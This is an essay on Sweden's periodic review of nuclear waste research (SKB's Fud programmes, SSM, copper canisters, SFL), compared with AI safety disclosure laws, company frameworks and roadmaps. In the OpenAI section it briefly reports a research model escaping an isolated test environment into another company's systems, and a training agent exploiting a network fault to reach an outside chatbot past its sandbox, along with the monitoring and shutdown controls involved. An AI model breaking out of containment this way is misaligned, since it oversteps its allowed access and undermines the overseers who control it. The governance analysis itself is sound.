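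SKB has only partly changed its plans. In the 2025 programme, it planned to shift its radiation studies from pure copper to the phosphorus-alloyed copper it will use for the canisters, but it was only considering whether to irradiate samples in water. SSM replied in March 2026 that irradiating samples in water was at least about as important as an experiment SKB had already decided to do, on whether radiation near the canister could lead to stress corrosion through nitrogen compounds. SSM had asked twice before and was still waiting for a firm plan.

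The consultation replies on the 2025 programme differed sharply. KTH considered the long-term safety of copper as a canister material unsatisfactory. It said SKB had taken none of KTH's new observations into account and had proposed no studies connected with KTH's work. KVA thought the state of knowledge was good but supported further corrosion studies.

Stockholms universitet's *Yttrande avseende Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s Fud-program 2025* (2025) credited SKB with valuable results on several forms of corrosion, but the university could not tell from the brief plans how far SKB had considered the Council's comments from 2022. Those comments came up again largely because Mats Harms-Ringdahl, a member of the Council until it closed, happened to prepare this part of the university's reply.

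SSM found that the remaining uncertainties gave no reason to question the canisters' ability to protect the fuel, and that SKB's research was generally well balanced. But it objected to how SKB had handled one critical result, from a 2023 study by Yue and colleagues of whether sulphide and other corrosive substances could penetrate copper without first reacting at its surface. SKB argued that penetration would slow with depth and remain marginal even over very long periods. SSM considered SKB's objections substantial but noted that SKB had based them on experiments it had no access to. It urged SKB to do a similar study itself.

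### When the company under review pays for the evidence

SSM's request follows from the law, which makes the reactor companies responsible for the research. Reviewers can identify a gap, but SKB normally chooses the laboratory, the material and the design of the experiment. It also decides when the work starts, unless the government sets a condition.

The Uppsala study shows little sign of bias towards SKB, which paid for it. The researchers published details of their own leak and explained why the steel made their hydrogen readings hard to interpret. VTT's results also support their findings. SKB's influence is easier to see in the choice of experiment. The panel had asked for a close copy of the KTH work, but SKB funded a study of very pure copper, and the result could not explain what had happened in the KTH vessels.

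The research could have been organised in other ways. SSM could have funded more experiments after leaks cut short the one it funded in 2011. The reactor owners would still have paid through their fees, but SSM would have chosen the design. In 2022, the Council wanted SKB to advertise at least some of its research projects and let researchers compete for them. Chuah's proposal for joint experiments would have gone further, because SKB and its critics could have agreed beforehand on the copper, the controls and what each possible result would mean.

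Even a well-designed joint experiment would have settled only part of the dispute. The KTH researchers began with pure water and later turned to hydrogen embrittlement and stress corrosion, and a copper surface that stays clean in pure water provides little evidence about either. SSM, unlike the critics, must also judge whether the remaining uncertainty threatens the safety of the repository, and it can reasonably say no while researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

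The reviews gave critics a hearing and led to experiments that SKB might not otherwise have paid for. But SSM's request for a new penetration study could easily lead to the same stalemate. If SKB tests different copper than Yue and colleagues did and finds less sulphide in it, the two sides will again argue about whether the metal or the method explains the difference.

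## Review and openness after a licence is granted

SSM asked for the new copper study in its review of the 2025 Fud programme. In that programme, SKB described its research on the spent fuel repository more briefly than before. The government has licensed that repository and the extension of SFR, and SSM now deals with both mainly through supervision. Supervision gives SSM more power over SKB but leaves universities, municipalities and critics with less to read.

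### What changes with the licence

SSM uses the Fud review mainly for facilities that are still being planned. It controls licensed facilities through supervision and the stepwise review, so it accepts a Fud programme that describes them only in outline, as parts of the whole waste system.

SKB was already moving in this direction. In the 2022 programme it listed its planned research in bullet points and said the stepwise review would contain more detail. When the government later required it to ask SSM how to report on licensed facilities, SKB held three information meetings with SSM. It then simplified the structure of the 2025 programme and cut the detail. Stockholms universitet quotes SKB's explanation that the programme should shrink as planned facilities come under SSM's supervision, and that detailed plans and results no longer belong in it.

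SSM declined to judge the substance of what SKB wrote about SFR, the encapsulation plant and the spent fuel repository, because it did not want to pre-empt its decisions in the stepwise review. It did not apply this rule strictly, since it assessed SKB's research on fuel, canisters, clay and rock subject by subject, and the copper study it asked for concerns a canister that only the licensed repository will use.

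SSM wants to narrow the programme further in one respect. It said future programmes should cover remaining questions, new questions and SKB's options if circumstances change. If SKB also included changes meant to save money, SSM would find it harder to judge the programme as a whole.

The Council had been worried about such changes. In December 2022, it pointed out that the bentonite SKB had mainly used in its trials had good properties but cost more than other types. If SKB chose a different clay, it would have to supplement or repeat some of its earlier studies. SKB must notify SSM of technical changes, but if it follows SSM's advice, outsiders may not read about them beforehand in a Fud programme.

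### The objections to a shorter programme

Stockholms universitet wrote that the cuts had reduced openness and made it harder for consultation bodies to examine the programme critically. It was most concerned about the canister. It read the government's licence decision as requiring SKB to show that the repository would be safe despite the five uncertainties the Land and Environment Court had listed in 2018, so it said SKB should describe its research plans on them in detail. The university added that outside comments could help SSM even if SSM took no position on licensed facilities in this review.

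The university may have read too much into the licence, but the government relied partly on the Fud research to ensure that SKB would take new results into account. If the programme no longer describes that research in detail, outsiders cannot tell whether SKB is doing so.

Two state agencies had trouble commenting on the programme. According to SSM's summary of the replies, the Geological Survey of Sweden praised SKB's research but found the programme less detailed and less transparent than the previous one. It could not easily judge why SKB had prioritised some research areas over others. The Swedish Geotechnical Institute called the programme pared down and general, and said it lacked reasons for the planned research and an account of how SKB would deal with the remaining uncertainties.

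The institute found this understandable because SKB had given SSM more detailed plans with its preliminary safety report. It suggested remedying the problem with a short summary of how the latest results had reduced uncertainty and led to the next activities. It also asked how SKB would collect critical data at repository depth during construction and use them to update its model of the site.

The county administrative board in Kalmar, which includes Oskarshamn, said the programmes were important for public insight and should cover licensed facilities too. The Swedish Nuclear Society and Women in Nuclear, which both support nuclear power, considered the programme well structured but also asked for a clearer account of what SKB had done since it received its licences.

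SSM held that the shorter account followed from the government's licensing decisions. It found SKB's account of the licensed facilities brief, but thought it still contributed to the openness the legislation aims at. In return, it expected a more coherent and detailed account of facilities without a licence. The licensing decisions explain why SKB shortened the programme, but the two agencies still could not judge the research from what SKB had written.

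SSM has a better case on control. It can withhold approval until SKB meets the requirements, and it can set a condition without waiting for the next programme. Two parallel reviews of the same facility could also reach conflicting conclusions. SKB's research does not become secret, because SKB's policy is to publish its results in the open literature.

However, published results come too late for outsiders to influence which research is done. Outsiders also have no guaranteed role in the stepwise review. In an information sheet from July 2022, Kärnavfallsrådet noted that the Nuclear Activities Act had no rules on participation after the licence. The government had written only that SSM intended to work with the municipality to ensure transparency. The Council also expected SKB to disclose less as the work became an industrial project, because some business agreements would require commercial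 and technical secrecy.

The stepwise review will also end when routine operation begins, after about 17 years by SKB's plans, and SKB will then spend another 40 to 45 years placing canisters in the rock under ordinary supervision. Tuija Hilding-Rydevik, the Council's vice chair, also saw a problem in basing the review on international practice for nuclear power plants. An inspector can check a plant's construction as it proceeds, but nobody can inspect what happens around a canister in a sealed hole. The Council therefore wanted a longer trial period than the planned three years, and a demonstration repository that SKB would monitor until final closure.

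Outsiders need money as well as documents to take part in reviews. At a Council seminar in May 2022, a representative of Östhammar said the municipality had support from the Nuclear Waste Fund only until the court decided on the environmental permit. Johan Swahn of the environmental group MKG said SSM had cut its support and MKG had to give staff notice. SKB and SSM would not say where future money should come from. When SSM asked for comments on the 2025 programme, MKG pointed to its own reply from three years earlier, most of which it considered still relevant.

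### SFL becomes the main subject of review

SFL, the repository for long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste, is the only repository that SSM still reviews fully through the Fud programme. SKB now plans to start building it in the mid-2040s, begin disposal in the 2050s and finish about ten years later. The planned opening is five to fifteen years later than in the 2010 programme. The last two reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, are due to close in 2045, about when construction begins.

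The design is still a concept. SKB says it must first learn more about what the waste consists of and which radioactive substances it contains. It needs this information to design containers and barriers, to decide whether its 2019 safety evaluation needs updating, and to draw up acceptance criteria (the rules for what waste the repository may take). Östhammar municipality understood this to mean that SKB would not reconsider the concept until it had finished collecting the information.

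SSM found that SKB's account of SFL was worded essentially the same as in the 2022 programme. SSM therefore had difficulty identifying any progress on the contents of the waste or the preliminary acceptance criteria, the two subjects SKB said it had concentrated on. In its 2022 review, SSM had also asked SKB to develop its siting factors and its process for choosing a site. Three years later, SSM found that most of this remained to be done.

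In this case, the review clearly did not direct SKB's work. SSM made a request, the government required SKB to consider SSM's comments carefully, and SKB submitted almost the same text again. Yet SSM concluded that SKB had met the government's conditions. In 2026, SSM responded to this weakness by proposing a condition that requires a consultation on SKB's plans for SFL before the 2028 programme.

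The timing matters most for the choice of site, because the 2028 programme is the last before the search begins, according to SKB's schedule. SKB plans to group its siting factors as it did for the spent fuel repository: safety after closure, technology, environment and health, and society. It also wants broad and stable local support. In its timetable, SKB assumes that SFL will be built at a place it already knows from the earlier search, such as Forsmark or the area around Laxemar and Äspö. If it has to investigate other places more extensively, SFL will open later.

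SSM accepts the factors and the plan for a stepwise search but fears that SKB will narrow the choice too soon. SKB has far more data on Forsmark and Laxemar than on other places, which makes a fair comparison difficult. SSM wants well-developed factors and a clear process before SKB decides how much work remains. It also wants long-term safety to guide the choice. The engineered barriers in SFL will gradually degrade while the waste is still radioactive, so the repository will depend more and more on the rock.

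The government asked for much the same for the spent fuel repository in December 1993. At that time SKB had a reason to search widely, because municipalities kept refusing. This time it has two municipalities that already host its facilities and a timetable that favours familiar sites, so SSM's review may be the only strong pressure to look elsewhere.

The county administrative board in Kalmar found a related gap. SKB planned no new climate studies for the next six years because it thought it already knew enough for the two licensed repositories. But nobody has chosen a site for SFL, and a different location could raise climate questions that SKB has not studied.

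Under current plans, demolition of every Swedish nuclear plant will have begun before SFL opens, so the long-lived waste will have to wait in interim stores. SKB wrote that steel tanks of waste from Barsebäck would move to another store so that the site could be released from regulatory control, but Östhammar municipality noted that SKB did not say which one. The municipality wanted future programmes to describe existing and planned stores more clearly, and warned that SFL could open well after the 2050s unless SKB gave it higher priority. SSM agreed that SKB had to report progress more clearly. It also said SKB had not explained how it would find enough skilled people for SFL while building the other facilities.

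### The end of the Council

The 2025 programme was reviewed without the Council. Under its 1992 and 2009 instructions, the Council was to close when the government decided on the spent fuel repository. New instructions in 2018 set its mandate to run until the end of 2022 and allowed extensions of up to five years at a time. In July 2022, the Social Democratic government announced that it would not extend the mandate. The Council asked for an extension in September, partly because the new government wanted to build more reactors, but the new government refused on 3 November. Both governments considered the Council's task complete once the repository had its licence.

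The Council disagreed, because SKB still had at least 70 years of work ahead. The Council also argued that the state, which takes over the repository after closure, needed more insight into SKB than SSM could provide with its focus on radiation safety. It proposed that the government either set up a new committee or pay for an independent, interdisciplinary research centre at a university.

The closing date left the Council (Kärnavfallsrådet) three months to review the 2022 programme instead of the usual nine. The Council wrote that its opinion was therefore much shorter than earlier ones and concentrated on the spent fuel repository. It thought SKB had become more open about the need for further research. But the later chapters gave too little information for it to judge whether the methods, costs and timetables were reasonable, and it considered the programme more of an operating plan than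 a research programme. The objections in 2025 were largely the same.

#### The proposed change to the law

Under chapter 17 of the Environmental Code, the government decided whether to permit a new reactor. In an annex to its final report, the Council proposed that the code allow a permit only if there were demonstrated methods for taking care of the reactor's spent fuel without harm to health or the environment. This requirement would apply both while the reactor was running and after it had closed.

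The Council wanted to link the research to the code's general rules on precaution, to draw attention to the knowledge that was still missing. It also wanted clearer demands for openness beyond the stepwise review. The proposed wording serves the first aim much better than the second, because it contains nothing about publishing plans, consulting outsiders or repeating the review. The wording resembles the 1984 rule for loading fuel into new reactors. The Council left open whether the Fud rules should also change, and presented its text as a first draft for others to develop.

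#### What the evaluators found

The Council hired Oxford Research to evaluate it. The evaluators had about two months for the main work and called their evaluation a preliminary study. They held interviews, read the Council's documents and counted its output. They judged the Council on whether it met its goals, whether its work was relevant to others, whether it worked efficiently, and whether it added something that other bodies did not.

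Grauers Berggren and colleagues interviewed people the Council had chosen, including all its current members. They acknowledged that this could have biased the results, but thought the selection suitable and noted that they had heard both negative and positive views.

They found that the Council had produced 149 publications and held 29 seminars, hearings or discussions since 2009. Municipalities and environmental groups valued the Council highly as an independent source of knowledge, and one municipality used its reviews to prepare its own replies. Industry, SSM and the ministry were more doubtful. Nearly everyone agreed that the Council had given opponents a place to meet and had brought ethical and social questions into a technical debate. Several people thought it had taken a more political position after its membership changed in 2015, and some of them welcomed this as greater independence.

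People from SSM and the ministry told the evaluators that the Council's position on copper corrosion had led SSM to carry out several studies, although some of these people thought the Council had gone beyond its role. Council members credited the Council with a social research programme that SKB ran from 2004 to 2011. These are the recollections of people involved, and the evaluators did not compare them with SKB's earlier plans. One researcher said it would have been interesting if SKB had been obliged to respond to the Council's comments.

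The Council's final report cited the evaluation as evidence that the Council had played an important part and that no existing body could replace it. The evaluators were more cautious. Most of their interviewees found it hard to see who else could do the job, but the evaluators wanted a larger study of whether a similar body would suit future needs. The evaluation is good evidence that municipalities and environmental groups would miss the Council, but weak evidence that the Council made the repository safer.

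### The plan for new reactors

In SOU (2025), the government inquiry into new nuclear power proposed keeping the three-yearly review for future reactor owners but dividing up the joint programme. Existing reactors would stay under the Nuclear Activities Act, and a new act on radioactive waste would cover new reactors.

| | Existing reactors today | New reactors under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The reactor companies jointly, through SKB | Each licence-holder separately |
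| What the programme covers | Research and plans for the whole waste system | Research for the waste and dismantling of that reactor |
| Where the long-term strategy is | In the programme | In a separate document from a national waste organisation |
| Who approves the programme | The government, after SSM's review | SSM |
| Outside consultation | SSM's established practice | A legal requirement |

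The inquiry's main reason was that new owners may have little in common. The present companies all ran large light-water reactors, needed repositories at about the same time and could use the same method. A future owner might use a different coolant or fuel and produce waste that does not suit KBS-3. The inquiry therefore wanted the research duty to grow with the uncertainty, so that the owner of a new type of reactor would have to do much more research than the owner of a conventional one whose fuel fits KBS-3.

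This would restore some of the older, wider meaning of "comprehensive". For example, a company that hoped to recycle its fuel might also have to study an alternative based on established knowledge until it had to choose. SSM would still review alternative methods, and would also check whether the research matched the national strategy and used what others already knew.

Each owner would report to SSM every three years once its reactor had entered routine operation, but not before 2030. Before that, SSM would examine the research plans when it considered the licence and approved each stage. All the programmes would be due at the same time, a year before the national strategy, so that SSM could look for research needs shared by several owners. The waste organisation, whose members would include the licence-holders and a state waste company, would prepare the strategy, and the government would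 adopt it.

Requiring consultation with outsiders would be an improvement, because SSM now sends out the Fud programme without an explicit legal duty to do so. But outsiders would have to read several programmes and a strategy to get the overview that SKB now provides in one document. SSM would also examine the licence application, supervise the reactor and approve the research. The inquiry considered SSM the right body to approve the research because each programme would raise technical questions about one reactor, while the government would keep control of the strategy.

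One proposal, in section 8.6 of the inquiry's report, would also affect the existing reactors. A programme would not need to cover any part of the waste system that already had a licence. An earlier inquiry suggested the same in 2019. The later inquiry argues that SSM's supervision and stepwise approval make it unnecessary to continue the programme for these parts. It makes an exception for work that continues after closure, such as preserving information about the repositories.

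The proposal would go further than the cuts of 2025. SKB has shortened its account of licensed facilities, but under the proposal it could leave those facilities out. For the existing reactors, the Fud programme would then deal mainly with SFL and dismantling, and once SFL had a licence there would be little left to review. The proposal would also remove one of the two safeguards the government relied on when it licensed the spent fuel repository in 2022.

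Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (SSM) and Milkas both commented on the inquiry's report in December 2025. SSM's reply, *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025), opens with the agency's own role in the proposed system. Milkas argued for a different system in *Kärnkraftprövningsutredningens delbetänkande Ny kärnkraft* (2025). It said the Land and Environment Court should decide on new reactors and repositories, after proceedings attended by the public, municipalities and environmental organisations as well as SSM and the applicant.

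Parliament passed new nuclear legislation in 2026, but on a different subject. Regeringen's *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), a bill of 5 March, proposed a new procedure for approving nuclear facilities. A related amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2006:647) om finansiering av kärntekniska restprodukter* (2026), shows that parliament adopted the bill and that the change took effect on 17 June. The new approval replaces the government's decision under chapter 17 of the Environmental Code, to which the Council had wanted to attach its requirement.

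The government appears not to have presented a bill on the inquiry's research proposals, and sections 11 and 12 of the Nuclear Activities Act remain unchanged. In July 2026, it sent out the inquiry's final report for comment (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av betänkandet Ny kärnkraft i Sverige*, 2026), but that report concerns emergency preparedness and liability for damage. Unless parliament acts before September 2028, SKB will write its next programme under the present rules, and SSM will again have to decide how much the programme should contain about repositories already licensed.

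## What AI developers must now disclose about their safety research

AI developers file and publish a good deal about safety, but little of it resembles a Fud programme, the research plan that Swedish law requires from reactor companies. A research plan states what a company intends to find out in the coming years. A risk framework sets out how a company tests its models, which results would count as warning signs and how it would respond. A model report describes the tests and safeguards for one model, usually around its release. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York, as enacted, require frameworks and model reports but not research plans. Some developers voluntarily publish research goals and assess their own progress.

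### Why a framework is not a research plan

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts frameworks, which are organisation-wide policies, with safety cases, which assess the risks of one system. A safety case is a particularly demanding kind of model report because it must present a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical risk framework. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

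In such a framework, a company can promise to hold back a model until the safeguards are good enough, without saying who will develop them, by when or with what money. For its repositories, SKB has to say at least who will do the work and by when, and reviewers complain when its answers are vague.

### The laws in the European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a risk framework, reassess it at least once a year, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.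 The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but Meta must still comply with the Act.

The Commission has stronger powers over a model than the Swedish government has over a Fud programme. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines. All these powers concern existing models and identified risks. Neither the Act nor the code gives the Commission a programme of future research to review.

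California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a risk framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office receives these documents but does not approve them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

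That last rule gives companies a reason to keep ambitious goals out of the documents they write for the law. At least two companies keep the two separate. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* covers specific legal duties in California and the EU, while its internal practices, some of which go further, stay under the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models OpenAI uses internally that might get around human oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents.

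New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. An office with its own staff could in time build expertise like SSM's, but the law directs it to focus on frameworks and incidents.

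### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The White House later named SpaceX in place of xAI.

The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an external auditor should assess it independently, and an independent board committee should receive reports from both and see that the company fixes any problems. Under the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates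 no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce "a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls" by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

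The roadmap is the closest thing to a research plan that a government has so far asked of AI developers. A company that takes it seriously would have to say which controls it lacks and when it expects to have them. But another company could fill the roadmap with controls it already knows how to build and leave out the problems nobody has solved. The state has no agreed role in judging the content.

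In October the task force also told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Unlike the consultation bodies in Sweden, outsiders could not read the rules of the American review.

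| Duty | Who files, and how often | Who reviews | What the reviewer can order | Research plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Fud programme | Reactor companies, through SKB, every three years | SSM, then the government | The government can set conditions on further research | Yes, covering at least six years |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk; a framework reassessed yearly and a report on each model | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can require risk reduction, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine | No |
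| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers; a framework reviewed yearly, a report with each new model, regular summaries of internal risks | Nobody approves the documents; the Office of Emergency Services receives some of them | Nothing about research; the attorney general can seek penalties | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers; frameworks and incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing about research; the state can seek penalties | No |
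| White House accord | Six signatories; a roadmap due by 31 December 2026 | Each company's own auditor and board committee | The state can order nothing under the accord | Only for safety controls |

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, mainly describes safeguards. OpenAI wrote it after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release.

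OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident that tested these safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

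This is useful to a reviewer, and more candid than much of what SKB writes about its setbacks. It also points to the research question that a Fud-style programme would have to address, which is what it would take for OpenAI to rely on alignment during training. The account gives no timetable for answering that question. The only unfinished work it describes is much smaller. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order and wants to cut the delay to zero.

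OpenAI promised more alignment research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company was shifting resources towards safety. An outsider would need budgets from before and after the shift to tell how large it was. The Council asked SKB for budgets for the same reason.

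The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds and the company's responses to them, so it belongs with the risk frameworks. DeepMind described its research in a long April 2025 paper on technical safety for artificial general intelligence. The paper explains which approaches DeepMind favours and why, and is more useful to other researchers than a list of deadlines would be. But readers cannot use it to check three years later whether DeepMind has done what it intended.

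### Anthropic's safety roadmap

The closest counterpart to Sweden's research programmes is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company's own policy has required it to publish since February 2026. The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress towards these goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments". It hopes that the deadlines will make its departments work together, and that other developers will publish their own goals. Anthropic withholds some passages from the public, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, can read the full version.

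The company logs every change, so outsiders can follow what became of the goals.

| Goal | What had happened by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report on how better data retention could improve safeguards | Finished in March; Anthropic decided in May not to set a new goal |
| "Moonshot" security research, first phase | Deadline moved from May to September; Anthropic judged the goals broadly achieved |
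| Internal attacks on its own safeguards | Met before the deadline of January 2027 |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Met in July; Anthropic later set two new policy goals |
| Keeping the model Claude in line with its published constitution | Retired, with no replacement yet |

The goal on internal testing shows how well this can work. Anthropic had said that its own testing should find more serious weaknesses than its bug bounties, in which outsiders earn money for getting past its protections. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties for its biological weapons safeguards, using eight questions for each of three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Because Anthropic had stated the test beforehand, readers can see what "met" means,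 though they still have to trust its scoring.

The moonshot projects are harder to judge. One was to explore how extreme security measures, such as networks cut off from the outside, would affect the company's daily work. Anthropic postponed the deadline because it wanted the staff for more urgent security improvements, which is a reasonable explanation. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and measured the loss of productivity, but had given less attention to the corresponding physical security. Whether that counts as "broadly achieved" depends on how much the physical security mattered, and Anthropic made that judgement itself.

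Alignment is the area closest to basic safety research, and Anthropic has had no dated goal for it since October. The company had kept its constitution public, made interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) part of its assessments, and tested its alignment arguments on models deliberately built with flaws, though it did less of this testing than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It has since retired the goal while it considers which goals would work best for alignment, and has promised to publish more of its thinking.

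Dropping a goal that no longer helps can be good management, and it is better than repeating an old plan, which is what SKB did with SFL. But SSM could challenge SKB about SFL. No outside body is responsible for asking Anthropic when it will again have a goal for alignment, or for proposing one.

Outsiders have some influence. Anthropic clarified its policy in April after readers pointed out two unclear passages. Swedish reviewers have often obtained similar wording changes from SKB. Anthropic's policy also provides for external review of its risk reports. Once its models can largely automate AI research, those reports must include the status of several roadmap goals, so an outside reviewer would see some of the roadmap's content. However, the reviewer assesses risk and cannot add a research project.

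The roadmap covers only a few months. Of the five dated goals in the October version, four are due by mid-January 2027 and the last in July. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027 and wants to meet most of the goals by then, so a six-year plan like Sweden's would make little sense to it.

### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known public commitment to safety research. It formed a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date to the effort over those four years.

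The announcement also included a rough research plan. The team would first build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on alignment research. For this, the team needed ways to supervise tasks that humans cannot judge well, search automatically for harmful behaviour and its internal causes, and test its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

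The promise of computing power was smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total after three years. OpenAI also did not say how it would measure the share or how much the team would get each year.

In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman system. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, with a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was better than the weaker model but below GPT-4's full ability. The method worked less well on the kind of data used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside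 researchers.

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

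A few days later, Fortune magazine reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has published no accounts that would confirm or refute this. The sources may have had grievances, but Leike's statement supports their claims. The four years would have ended in July 2027.

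No authority had received the plan, and OpenAI did not have to explain to anyone why it dropped the plan. The public learned of the problems because two prominent people left and one of them chose to speak publicly. SKB could also fall behind on promised research, but it would have to account for that work in its next programme.

### Proposals for compulsory research

Several researchers have proposed a minimum share of spending for AI safety research. In October 2023, scientists from China and Western countries met at Ditchley Park in England and called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked both companies and public funders for the same share. They argued that the main technical problems were unsolved, that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of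 AI publications concerned safety, and that companies have an incentive to prioritise capability because others bear much of the harm. Both proposals were appeals to companies and funders, and a legislature would still have to decide who measures the spending.

Counting it would be difficult, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could reach a third largely by relabelling work it already does. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with models' general capabilities, and warned that developers could present gains in capability as progress on safety. A share also measures only what a company spends. Swedish law sets no percentage and makes the reactor companies pay for whatever research disposal requires. This works only because people can say roughly what a finished repository needs.

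Competition between developers is a reason to make any such duty compulsory. Anthropic says in its policy that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For this reason, it no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do. It suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

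OpenAI makes a similar proposal for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants such documents to become full safety cases, but admits that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

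A rule of this kind would compel research indirectly, because a developer without a convincing argument would need better evidence before it could proceed. Sweden's Conditions Act worked in much the same way, but the 1984 act that replaced it added a duty to continue the research. OpenAI's proposal covers the evidence a developer needs before it proceeds, but leaves open what the developer must keep studying afterwards.

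## Whether periodic review could discipline AI safety research

A duty like the one in the Nuclear Activities Act would require AI developers to regularly file a plan for their safety research. An authority would review the plan, and the government could attach conditions. This would cover what OpenAI's proposal leaves open.

Nobody appears to have proposed reviewing AI safety research the way Sweden reviews nuclear waste research. People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually have reactors or weapons in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys such comparisons, and the ideas it collects for domestic safety rules concern risk thresholds, liability for accidents and incident reporting. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the regulation of nuclear energy or finance might be the right model for the most advanced AI systems, but it did not mention waste research.

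The argument therefore has to be built from the Swedish side. It concludes that periodic review would make developers do useful safety research they would otherwise neglect, and it needs six premises:

1. Reviewers have a fixed goal by which to judge the plans.
2. The company will still be there when the work is due, and so will the money.
3. Reviewers can tell a good research plan from a bad one.
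4. A plan stays current for as long as a review cycle lasts.
5. The company needs something from the state, so it takes conditions seriously.
6. Companies can publish enough of their plans for outsiders to comment.

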